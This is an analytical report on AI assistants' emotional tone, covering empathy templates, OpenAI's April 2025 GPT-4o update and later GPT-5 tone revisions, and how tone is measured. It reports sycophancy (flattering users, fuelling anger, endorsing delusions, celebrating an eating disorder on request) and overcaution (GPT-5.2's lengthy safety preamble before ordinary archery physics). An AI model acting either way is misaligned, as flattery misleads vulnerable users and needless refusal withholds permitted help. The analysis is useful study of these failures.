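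Researchers disagree about whether believing that an AI wrote a reply makes it seem less empathic. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite several studies that found this effect, but *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) did not find it.

### Why both findings can be true

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Almajed and ALdayel tested a much weaker model than GPT-4 or Claude Opus 4.6, and compared its replies with the ones forum members had voted to the top. Many people who write and vote on a grief forum have presumably lost someone themselves. In the blind comparisons, the human replies usually came from paid strangers or volunteers responding to a text they were given.

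In Almajed and ALdayel's data, annotators preferred the model's reply for two-thirds of the mild posts but only a third of the severe ones. A study that mixes bereavement with quarrels and travel problems could therefore give the models a high average even if they handled bereavement badly.

The researchers also asked different questions. An empathy rating of 4 out of 5 describes the whole reply, while a label such as "minimising" identifies a particular fault. A reply could begin with an apology and a careful summary of the user's loss, then recommend a daily walk and plenty of water. A rater might well give it a 4 because of the opening, while an annotator might label it minimising because of the advice.

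Better models may still make this mistake less often. Nobody seems to have tested this by applying Almajed and ALdayel's labels to replies from a leading model, which would be fairly easy.

### The template behind the sympathy

Replies that combine sympathy with advice are very common. Gueorguieva and colleagues sorted the parts of each reply into ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating their feelings, giving advice and asking questions. They searched for an order of tactics that would describe as many replies as possible. In the template they found, a reply may open with an expression of feeling ("I'm really sorry to hear that"). It then paraphrases and validates, perhaps adds encouragement, and moves on to advice and information. More reassurance and advice can follow.

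In their first study, this template matched between 83 and 90 per cent of each model's replies and 40 per cent of the human ones. The researchers had developed it on those same replies, so they tested it again on 1,000 new posts with newer versions of the models. This time it matched 60 to 83 per cent of the models' replies and 6 per cent of the human ones, which were now popular Reddit comments. When a model's reply matched, the template typically covered more than four-fifths of it.

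Human replies do differ from the models' replies, but part of the contrast comes from the template, which has no place for a personal story and so cannot match any reply that opens with one. In the second study, 68 per cent of the Reddit comments included something about the writer's own life, while none of the models' replies in the first study did. Models that avoid inventing personal losses will inevitably sound more alike than bereaved people do.

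The template isn't especially cheerful either. It begins by acknowledging the trouble, and encouragement is optional. The advice is the likelier problem for someone in grief. In the first study, 89 to 99 per cent of the models' replies contained advice, as did 89 per cent of the human replies. In the second, 55 to 81 per cent of the models' replies did. Someone who loses his temper over video games, as one poster did, may welcome a list of coping strategies, but a person whose father died yesterday may not. Bai and colleagues' early models had a cruder version of the same fault, recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure.

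Gueorguieva and colleagues argue that using one template for every kind of trouble implies some insensitivity to context. That seems right about structure, but the order of tactics is weak evidence of emotional range. "I'm so sorry" and "Oh no, that's rough!" both count as expressions of feeling in the template, even though they differ in tone.

The researchers also expect people to notice the pattern after several conversations, which would help explain why users complain about replies that raters like. Raters in the first study saw at most eight replies, from a mix of writers. Shi and colleagues ran a month-long experiment with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. When the conversations turned personal, participants' preferences shifted from humans towards AI, so if they noticed a formula, it didn't put them off overall.

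## How has tone gone wrong in assistants people use?

Much of what is publicly known about tone failures in finished products comes from ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the chatbot too flattering. In August it had to make a new model, GPT-5, warmer because users found it cold. By early 2026 people were complaining that ChatGPT lectured them and offered comfort they hadn't asked for. OpenAI described these changes as it made them, and it explained in some detail what it thought had gone wrong with the April update.

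### The flattering update

ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025 was GPT-4o, then about a year old. OpenAI had already revised its personality several times, and another update reached all users on 25 April. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) described the update as an improvement in problem-solving and in how the model saved memories. They also described "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations.

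Users found the changes to ChatGPT obvious. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the chatbot uncritically praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. People online called the excessive praise "glazing".

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated GPT-4o flattered users, but it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A uniformly upbeat chatbot wouldn't do that. If a user were furious with her sister, it would try to cheer her up or point out the sister's good side, whereas the updated GPT-4o might have told her she was right to be furious.

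The update therefore seems to have made ChatGPT go along with the user's mood. It would sound excited about a business plan and indignant about a family quarrel. That is a wide emotional range, so the best-known case of an over-positive chatbot is a poor example of uniform cheerfulness. However, OpenAI published no tone scores, so the actual range is unknown.

### What changed in training

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores ChatGPT's replies with several reward signals. They cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight of each signal helps determine what the model learns.

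The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can combine to cause harm. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows each reply's combined score as users' ratings count for more of the total.

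| Weight of users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If one change moves 20 per cent of the weight to signals of this kind, the honest reply stays well ahead. After two such changes, the flattering reply leads by only 0.02, but preference training can amplify a small difference in reward, as the calculation with upbeat answers showed. OpenAI has not published its real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

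Four days after the update, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. As a result, the model was "overly supportive but disingenuous". The two explanations are compatible. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one reply, but a compliment that pleases at first may grate once every idea has received it.

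Neither account identifies harmlessness training as a cause. The new pressure to flatter came from users' approval, which supports the earlier finding that raters' tastes are a more likely source of cheerfulness than safety data. OpenAI did not say exactly what its primary signal measured, so it's unclear whether safety judgements had helped limit the flattery.

Memory, the information an assistant stores about a user, may have worsened sycophancy for some people. OpenAI had seen cases of this but had no evidence of a broad effect.

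### Why the tests didn't stop it

OpenAI's checks before releasing the update included offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good. These evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance separately from those tests.

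In its safety evaluations, OpenAI mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, though it also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. A model can pass such tests and still flatter someone who is about to quit a job on impulse.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare it with the old one. These users seemed to like it. But the measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training. If that feedback favours agreeable replies, a model trained on it should do well in the test because it is too agreeable.

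The only warning came from experienced staff, whom OpenAI asks to talk to each new model before launch in what it informally calls "vibe checks". Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

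The testers' reaction suggests that tone can be a useful warning sign. They noticed that the assistant's manner seemed wrong before anyone had measured the flattery and agreement that came with it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. That could reduce the fault within hours, but OpenAI still thought it necessary to replace the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

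OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, consider trials with volunteers and announce small changes more openly.

Some users were sorry to lose the update. TechRadar's *ChatGPT isn’t just hyping you up* quotes one who said, "It made me feel good, like it's my bestie". Reactions like this help explain the favourable A/B test. The article's explanations of the praise come from executives at other AI companies, so they are informed opinions at best. One of them, Alan Bekker of eSelf AI, worries that people may mistake the way ChatGPT talks to everyone for personal regard.

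### GPT-5 and the complaint of coldness

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default for all logged-in users. The company described the model's standard style as "clear, neutral, and adaptable". Eight days later it announced a warmer version because users had found the original "too reserved and professional". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reported that people thought the model was too cold.

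The revision added small acknowledgements, such as "Good question" or a brief mention of the user's circumstances. OpenAI distinguished these from sycophancy, which it defined as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". It reported no increase in sycophancy on the internal tests it had used for the original GPT-5.

That definition leaves out some of the behaviour in the April episode, such as fuelling someone's anger, which isn't flattery and can sound sincere. OpenAI's internal tests may have covered such behaviour anyway, but its announcement gave no scores.

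Acknowledging the user's circumstances ties the reply to the situation, so it could make the tone fit better. "Good question" can be said in reply to almost any question, and a model that uses it often will sound more upbeat on average without responding any better to what people tell it. It would be the wrong tone for someone who has just asked how to arrange a funeral.

The warmer version also drew an immediate backlash, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought "the real solution" was to let users customise ChatGPT's style much more, BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) reported.

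OpenAI had already started doing this. GPT-5 came with four optional personalities: a sarcastic Cynic, an emotionless Robot, a warm Listener and a playful Nerd. In November the company expanded and renamed the choices, and in December it let users adjust warmth, enthusiasm and emojis separately. A user can now ask for more warmth and less enthusiasm, or the reverse, which reflects the distinction between affection and cheer.

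Some users also remained attached to older models. On 12 August 2025 OpenAI restored GPT-4o for all paying users, and it stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. In September 2025 the company postponed retiring an older voice mode because, in its words, it was "special to some folks". Some of the complaints about GPT-5 may therefore have been about losing a familiar manner, regardless of how GPT-5 itself sounded.

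### Warmer again, then more measured

The default tone kept changing. These are the main revisions to the text chatbot that OpenAI announced after August 2025.

| Date | Model | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Better recognition of distress, with supportive and grounding language |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | More conversational |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context |
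| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and less declarative phrasing |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasing offers at the end of replies |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer needless follow-up questions and emojis |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural in everyday conversation |
| 6 July 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant Mini | Better calibrated tone |

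"Instant" models are the fast models that answer most everyday messages. OpenAI's notes through October 2026 mention several newer models, including GPT-6, but no further change to warmth or enthusiasm in text conversations.

OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as warmer by default. To show the difference, it gave GPT-5 and the new model a message from a stressed user who wanted relaxation tips. GPT-5 began with a few "simple, effective ways" to ease stress, then listed breathing and muscle exercises under a heading with a meditation emoji. Like the flat reply about the dead dog, this response gives useful advice but doesn't open by acknowledging how the person feels. Not everyone would mind, because GPT-5 provided the tips the user asked for.

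In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and less than three weeks later, in February, it made the same model more measured. The January revision changed only the system prompt, so it involved no safety fine-tuning.

### Lectures and unwanted comfort

In March, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledges that the older model could seem "preachy" on sensitive topics, and that its tone sometimes felt "cringe" because it was overbearing or assumed too much about users' intentions and emotions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI releases ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and says it’s less “cringe”* compares the older model to an overbearing mother.

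One of OpenAI's examples is a request for help calculating trajectories for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 agreed to help, then explained at length that it couldn't offer guidance on hitting a real target. It suggested fictional numbers or a story instead before getting to the physics. GPT-5.3 asked for details such as the arrow's weight and the distance, and worked through an example.

In this case, a concern for safety did spoil the tone. OpenAI attributes the long preamble to GPT-5.2's attempt to explain its safety boundaries. The preamble was wary and long-winded, not cheerful, much like the over-cautious early assistants that Bai and colleagues described. OpenAI did not say whether harmlessness training, the system prompt or something else produced the behaviour.

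In another example, a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 opened with "you’re not broken, and it’s not just you", though the user hadn't suggested they were broken. Someone in despair might find this comforting, but someone grumbling casually would probably find it patronising. The reply was too consoling for the message, even though it wasn't too cheerful.

One possible explanation is that language meant for people in crisis spread to ordinary conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI, guided by mental health experts, trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress and respond in a supportive, grounding way. OpenAI later cut back on phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." in GPT-5.3, which could suit a panicking user but hardly anyone else. OpenAI hasn't drawn this connection, and GPT-5.2 was a later model than the one it adjusted in October, so this is a guess.

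It's also doubtful how much the new model improved on this point. OpenAI praises GPT-5.3 for answering the dating question directly, without the unhelpful reassurance, but most of the reassurance remains in a less conspicuous form. The new reply opens with the claim that people who struggle with dating there usually have nothing wrong with them. It later adds that the user might not be the problem and that the difficulty is usually not a personal failure. It also includes a new compliment, that dating is harder for "high-quality people".

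The new reply also includes details about the user that aren't in the printed question. It describes what they want from a relationship "based on how you talk about relationships" and mentions their upcoming move to New York. These details may have come from stored memories of earlier conversations. If they didn't, GPT-5.3 was making the kind of assumption that OpenAI said it had reduced.

GPT-5.3 made a smaller mistake in tone in a poem about a Philadelphia postman's last day at work. The poem is more restrained than the old model's and ends quietly as he closes the final mailbox. OpenAI thought this ending read more naturally than the old one. The words do, but the mailbox emoji after them doesn't suit the quiet tone.

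OpenAI chose these examples itself, and one pair of replies can't show how a model usually behaves. The company published figures for accuracy but no comparable figures for tone. On questions about subjects such as medicine and law, for instance, GPT-5.3 made up facts 26.8 per cent less often than earlier models when it could search the web. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT could sound stilted or overly literal in languages such as Japanese and Korean.

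Several of the sample replies from both models ended with an offer that began "If you want", and one promised "an interesting signal" about baseball's future. OpenAI made its next correction within two weeks, announcing on 16 March that it was reducing such teasers, including phrases such as "You'll never believe…". The teasers have an eager tone, but they resemble advertising more than encouragement.

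### Celebration when the subject is grave

During the April 2025 episode, a user pretending to have an eating disorder told ChatGPT they welcomed the symptoms and asked for affirmations celebrating them. ChatGPT wrote the affirmations in a triumphant tone, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

The tone was badly wrong, but the user had asked for it. ChatGPT celebrated as requested when it should have declined and expressed concern, so the case doesn't show that it was spontaneously cheerful about illness. The same compliance would be fine in a birthday speech. The new reward signal may have made ChatGPT more willing to comply, but testing this would require giving the previous version the same request.

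Most of the danger came from the content. A sober reply endorsing the same behaviour would also have been dangerous, perhaps more so if it sounded like medical advice. The triumphant tone may have added to the harm by making the illness sound like an achievement, but a single exchange can't show how much. The user was also only pretending to be ill, so the exchange can't show how such a reply would affect someone who was.

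The same distinction applies to reports of delusions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the April update as endorsing harmful ideas. The brief responded to a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill about people whose conversations with chatbots had sent them "spiraling". A user who believes that strangers are following him could be harmed if a chatbot agrees, and it hardly matters whether the chatbot sounds cheerful or serious. A gentle tone might make the agreement more persuasive, but it could equally help the user accept a correction.

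OpenAI treated the April behaviour as a possible safety concern, citing mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It also said that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had become much more common within a year. A flattering tone that was merely annoying in a conversation about a business plan could now reach people asking whether to stop a treatment or leave a marriage.

Incidents like these prove that a fault exists, but they don't show how common it is. People share the replies that shock them, and some users try to provoke the worst ones. ChatGPT also has so many users that rare failures look common. About 500 million people were using it each week in April 2025, so if one in 10,000 of them received a badly misjudged reply in a given week, that would be 50,000 people.

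## How can a wrong tone be measured?

To find out how often an assistant's tone is wrong, researchers need a score they can apply to thousands of ordinary replies. The score has to measure how well each reply's tone fits the situation, because average sentiment can hide mismatches. It also has to be unaffected by the reply's subject, its length or whether it agrees with the user.

### Scoring tone against the situation

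Give each situation a score s from −2 (grave, such as a death) to +2 (joyful, such as a wedding), and give each reply a tone score t, which is negative for unpleasant emotion and positive for pleasant emotion. A straight line can then summarise how an assistant's tone depends on the situation:

t = a + b · s

Here a is the assistant's tone when the situation is neutral, and b is how much its tone changes with each unit of s. We assume for convenience that the fitting tone is 0.5·s. A fitting reply then leans the same way as the situation but less strongly, so the assistant sounds sad about a death but less bereft than the user. The error is the actual tone minus the fitting one, or a + (b − 0.5)·s.

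The table applies this to three invented assistants. The average covers equal numbers of prompts at each of the five levels from −2 to +2.

| Assistant | Average tone | Error at s = −2 | Error at s = 0 | Error at s = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 + 0.5·s | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

An assistant whose tone fit every one of these prompts would average 0. The second assistant also averages 0, even though it is too bright for the death and too flat for the wedding. The third has a worse average, but its error on the death prompt is half the second's.

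The numbers a and b in the line separate two problems that an average combines. If a is above 0, the assistant is too positive overall. If b is below 0.5, its emotional range is too narrow. Over the same prompts, the mean squared error is a² + 2·(b − 0.5)², where 2 is the average of s². The error is 1.5 for the first assistant, 0.5 for the second and 0.25 for the third. Real replies also scatter around the line, which adds to the error, so an assistant with the right a and b could still occasionally reply too cheerfully to a bereaved user.

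In these terms, the general shift that Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks more like a fall in *a* than a change in *b*. Average sentiment alone couldn't show whether the model had become sadder in general or only when users had bad news.

### What the instruments pick up besides tone

Researchers have at least six ways to get a tone score, and each can respond to something else.

| Instrument | What it records | What can distort the result |
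|---|---|---|
| Word list | Pleasant and unpleasant words in the reply | A sad or happy subject |
| Emotion classifier | The likeliest emotion label for a piece of text | The subject, and the kind of text it learned from |
| Model judge | Another language model's score or choice | Length and generic warmth |
| Human rating of fit | How well a reader thinks the tone suits the situation | How much the reader likes the reply |
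| Paired preference | Which of two replies someone prefers | Any other difference between the replies |
| Internal probe | Model activity linked to an emotion concept | Emotions that the reply never expresses |

A word list may score a flat reply about burial and cremation as sad because its subject is sad, and a gentle reply about the dog's happy life as cheerful. The researchers behind Arena's sentiment ranking tried to avoid this by telling their model judge to ignore how happy or sad the subject was. Word lists and classifiers also usually score the reply alone, so they can measure t but not s.

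A model judge can read the user's message too. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, used judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that they agreed with people on 78.7 per cent of 1,125 comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. Agreement fell to 61.3 per cent when the human annotators had no clear consensus. When the judges disagreed with people, they tended to favour warm but generic replies, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way." Such a judge could easily overlook the formulaic sympathy that Gueorguieva and colleagues found in models' replies.

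Length can also mislead a judge. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), two models wrote much longer replies than the others, which made the replies look detailed and raised their ratings for specificity and engagement. *EmplifAI* (2026), which presents a collection of Japanese medical dialogues, advises checking model judges against human raters, particularly on empathy.

The scoring rules can also hide failures. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes a scale for how an assistant handles signs of suicide, self-harm or abuse. Conversations without such signs get 10 out of 10 by default. If most conversations in a collection are ordinary, the average on that scale could be high even if the assistant did badly in the few where somebody was in danger.

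Human raters have their own bias. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers' ratings with those of experts. Median agreement was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect, and the crowdworkers were consistently more generous. The choice of rater can change the result, as it can when annotators disagree about replies to grief.

Raters may also fail to notice when a supportive reply endorses the user's view of events. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts as itself, as a close friend and as a therapist. Both personas were more soothing than the default. The friend endorsed the user's view more often than the default did, while the therapist endorsed it less often and offered other interpretations more often. Lay raters found the versions similarly helpful and desirable, and they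 noticed only 60 per cent of the endorsements that two clinically trained annotators had both identified.

Preferences are also limited because they show which reply was better but not what was wrong with the other. If both replies to a bereaved user are too cheerful, the rater still picks one. A ranking built from such choices can't show whether the lower-ranked models were too cheerful, too flat or just too long.

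Internal probes don't measure what the user reads, so they are most useful alongside scores of the text, to show where the two diverge.

### A study that measured agreement instead

Mistaking something else for tone can undermine a study. For *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't* (2025), Bardol wrote 52 questions in neutral, positive and negative versions and collected one GPT-4 answer to each of the 156 prompts. The paper reports that GPT-4 "rebounds" from negative prompts into neutral or positive answers, except on sensitive topics, where alignment keeps its answers nearly the same across the three versions. This sounds like direct evidence that training makes a chatbot relentlessly positive.

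The negative prompts are sceptical rather than sad. One reads, "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration. Don't you think so?" The positive version says the benefit is obvious. The two versions therefore push the model towards different beliefs, and neither shows much about how the user feels.

The rating has the same problem. GPT-4 had to rate its own answer in the same response as affirmative, negative or neutral, based on the *position* it took on the question, which measures stance rather than emotion. "Yes, the illness is terminal" would count as positive, and "No, the lump isn't cancer" as negative.

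For the sceptical prompts, even the stance is ambiguous. An answer that coffee does help is positive about coffee but disagrees with the user. If GPT-4 labelled such answers positive, the "rebound" may only mean that it didn't change its answer when the user expressed doubt. That would be a sign of low sycophancy and would have little to do with comforting the user.

The published numbers also conflict. Bardol gives the answers to each version as percentages, which convert to these counts.

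| Version of the prompt | Neutral answers | Positive answers | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 28 | 18 | 6 |
| Neutral | 38 | 8 | 6 |
| Positive | 25 | 26 | 1 |
| Sum | 91 | 52 | 13 |
| Total stated in the paper | 91 | 44 | 21 |

Eight answers are counted as positive in one place and negative in the other. The text also states that 14 of the 52 negative prompts got negative answers, but the percentages imply six. The abstract gives figures of about 58 per cent neutral and 28 per cent positive for negative prompts, but these are the shares for all 156 prompts.

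The claim that alignment flattened answers on sensitive topics has weaker support. If it had, the wording of the prompt should have made little difference. In Bardol's own table, 67 per cent of negatively worded prompts on these topics got negative answers and none got positive ones. Of the positively worded prompts, 40 per cent got positive answers and none got negative ones. The answers seem to have followed the wording more closely here than in the full set of questions. Even if the answers had been flat, the study couldn't have attributed that to safety training, because it didn't include a version of GPT-4 without it.

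More broadly, Bardol worries that a user's emotional wording distorts the information they get. Two larger studies are somewhat reassuring, at least about accuracy. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing one of six emotions before questions from six standard tests. Accuracy usually changed very little, though the effects varied more on questions about social situations.

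Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, in *Sticks and Stones*, ran 28,000 trials on five leading models from 2026. Accuracy after positive and negative wording differed by 0.04 percentage points, and the margin of error ruled out a difference of more than about half a point. They also traced an earlier claim, that emotional prompts raise accuracy by 8 to 115 per cent, to tests with only 13 to 20 items. Neither study measured the tone of the replies, so GPT-4 could still have become more soothing when users were upset, and Bardol's data can't show whether it did.

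### Tests of emotional fit

Newer tests score the reply against the user's situation, and some penalise flatness as well as misplaced cheer. *EmoOmni* (2026), which covers spoken replies, gives 2 points to a voice that suits the user's emotion, 1 to a polite but flat voice, and 0 to a frivolous reply to a sad user. *LikeBench* (2025) includes the joyful message "I finally got into MIT!" and gives a poor score to an assistant that responds neutrally to an excited user. The always-neutral assistant would lose points on both tests, despite its perfect average.

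*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of models. Its test, FACET, includes a part called "emotion matching", which assesses whether a reply's tone suits the user's emotional state. In the paper's example, a user's boyfriend has cancelled a date that she spent a long time planning. The failing reply calls this a great chance to focus on herself and urges her to stay positive. The good reply compares her disappointment to a balloon deflating.

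Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of replies, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings. These ratings come from chess, and a higher number means more expected wins.

| Model | Emotion matching, English | Emotion matching, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1090 | 1008 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1073 | 1065 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 1047 | 1283 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1045 | 1056 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1040 | 1021 |
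| Kimi K2 | 1004 | 1051 |
| Grok 4 | 968 | 936 |
| Qwen3-235B | 816 | 1130 |
| GPT-5 | 653 | 758 |

GPT-5 came last at matching emotion in both languages. On the usual Elo scale, DeepSeek-R1 would beat it in English more than nine times out of ten. Lv and colleagues describe GPT-5 as briefly validating a user's feelings and then switching to a structured list of solutions, which fits users' complaints in August 2025 that it was cold. So it probably scored badly for being too businesslike, not too cheerful. A penalty for long replies may also have lowered its score. The judge was one of the competitors, but its middling rank suggests that it didn't favour itself much.

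*HEART*, in contrast, put GPT-5 first. The researchers took 300 conversations in which someone sought support, some about grief or conflict, and had people and 16 models write the next reply. GPT-5 had an Elo rating of 1612, compared with 1541 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 1510 for the best human and 1471 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Polaris 4.0 came second with 1604, but it is made by Hippocratic AI, where some of the researchers work. The two sets of ratings aren't on a common scale, but GPT-5 came first in one and last in the other, so the tests almost certainly reward different things. *HEART* also gives credit for useful next steps and for staying within the supporter's role, while emotion matching focuses on tone.

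*HEART* included 20 conversations in which the person seeking support was angry, sceptical or resistant. The human writers were more likely to acknowledge the tension or set a boundary, while the models tended to repeat their reassurance. In these conversations, leading models only matched the average human, whom they had beaten elsewhere. Testing only single replies to cooperative users would not have revealed this pattern.

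Users are probably the best judges of the tone of the replies they receive. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) recorded 200 conversations between 11 American adults and several older chatbots. Each conversation had at least five exchanges, and topics ranged from hobbies to debt and breakups. Afterwards, the participants answered questions about each reply, including whether its tone was appropriate for the moment and whether the chatbot had matched how serious the situation felt. They also recorded what they would have preferred.

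Lubrano and colleagues then tested 11 newer models, mostly on how well they could predict these judgements. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which of two replies a participant preferred, with 64.6 per cent accuracy against 50 per cent for guessing. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on average ranked the replies slightly in reverse of the participants' order. Knowing what a user wants is also a different skill from writing it, so a model that predicts well may still write poor replies.

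The models did draft their own replies, but only Mistral Large, one of the 11, scored them. Each score averaged four qualities, including emotional appropriateness and how well the tone matched. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.844 out of 1, while Qwen 2.5 scored 0.691. These scores had little relation to the other measures, and Lubrano and colleagues treat them as supplementary. *AttuneBench* therefore has human judgements of tone only for the older chatbots.

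In a small pilot, three people tried to predict the participants' preferences in seven conversations. Their accuracy ranged from 50 to 72 per cent, so the least accurate did no better than chance. If people often can't tell which reply a user preferred, ratings by outsiders are an unreliable substitute for asking the user.

Simulated users avoid the cost of recruiting people, but they can build in the wrong goal. In *EmoLLM* (2026), one model plays the user and another decides whether the conversation has reached a satisfactory emotional resolution. One of the measures is emotional gain per turn:

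gain per turn = (e_T − e_0) / T

Here e_0 and e_T are the simulated user's emotional scores at the start and end, and T is the number of turns. This measure may suit conversations about a quarrel or a stressful day. But when the user is bereaved, it rewards the assistant that cheers them up fastest, even though someone who is still sad after six exchanges may have had the conversation they needed.

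### What a sound test would need

*AttuneBench*, *HEART* and FACET compare finished assistants with each other. To test whether training causes the upbeat tone, a study would also need to include the matching base models and two versions of a model that differ only in harmlessness training, and have every model continue the same transcripts.

The situations should vary in gravity while the subject stays the same. For example, a user could write that a lump turned out to be cancer, that it was harmless, or that the test results are due tomorrow. All three concern illness, so a change in the reply's tone is more likely due to the news than to the subject. With several such sets, including joyful versions, researchers could estimate a and b instead of a single average. Some conversations should also run for many turns, since Gemma 3's distress appeared only after repeated rejections.

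Each version should answer each message many times. If an assistant replies too brightly to a death once in 20 attempts, a single sample has a 5 per cent chance of catching it, while 20 samples have a 64 per cent chance. Comparing versions also takes many replies. If tone scores typically scatter by 0.8 around the line, the standard error of the difference in b between two versions is 0.8/√n, where n is the number of independent replies from each, spread evenly over the five levels. With 50 replies it is 0.11, so a real change of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 it is about 0.025. Twenty replies to the same message aren't fully independent, however, so researchers also need many different situations.

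Raters should include people who have lived through what the messages describe, since other raters can only imagine it. Their scores for how a good reply to each message should sound could also replace the assumed 0.5·s. They will disagree, so a good test would report the spread of their scores and count a reply as a mismatch only when it falls outside that spread. The test would also have to recruit widely. In *AttuneBench*, all 11 models were worse at tracking the emotions of participants with a mental health diagnosis, but only five participants had one, so a few individuals could account for much of the gap.

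The right tone may also depend on culture. In FACET's emotion-matching results, Qwen3 came second in Chinese and second to last in English, although the researchers had checked that the two versions of each scenario were equivalent. A single model judged the responses in both languages, so the gap could reflect Qwen3's writing, the judge model's bias or real differences in what readers expect. *HEART* is mostly limited to English and Western ideas of support. Testing an assistant used around the world would require messages written in each language rather than translated, and local raters to decide what tone fits.

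## Is a wrong tone a safety problem?

A developer with a sound test of tone would still have to decide how much a bad score matters. Three exclamation marks in a chatbot's answer about pasta will irritate some users but harm nobody. A wrong tone becomes a safety problem when it makes serious harm more likely, for example by leading someone to ignore a symptom, give up on finding help or believe something false.

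People who think a wrong tone can be a safety problem make four claims: that cheerfulness makes danger sound smaller, that it harms people in crisis or drives them away, that training a model to be warm makes it less accurate, and that a pleasant tone hides what is happening inside the model. A large experiment supports the claim about accuracy. The claims about danger and crisis have much less evidence, because few experiments keep the words the same and change only the tone.

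### Does cheerfulness make danger sound smaller?

The closest experiment is *The effect of varied physician affect on recall, anxiety, and perceptions* (Shapiro, Boggs and colleagues, 1992), which showed 40 women at risk of breast cancer one of two videos of an oncologist presenting mammogram results. The doctor and the results were the same in both, but in one the doctor seemed worried. Women who saw the worried doctor thought the situation was more severe, felt more anxious and had faster pulses.

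Manner alone can therefore change how serious medical news seems. When a situation is ambiguous, as it was in the video, a doctor's worry is a kind of evidence, because the patient may reasonably guess that the doctor has seen similar results turn out badly. A user can't learn anything from the tone of a chatbot that is cheerful about everything, but could still take the cheer as good news if they interpret it as they would a doctor's.

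This is an inference, because the researchers compared a worried doctor with an unworried one and did not test a cheerful one. The women who saw the worried doctor also remembered significantly less of the information, so a chatbot that sounded alarmed might convince users that their symptoms were serious but leave them unsure what to do.

Jonsson, Nass and colleagues (2005), in *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State*, showed 40 people either happy or upsetting film clips and then had them play a driving game. A recorded passenger made the same 36 remarks to everyone, in either an energetic or a subdued voice. Drivers whose mood matched the voice had fewer than half as many accidents as those whose mood didn't.

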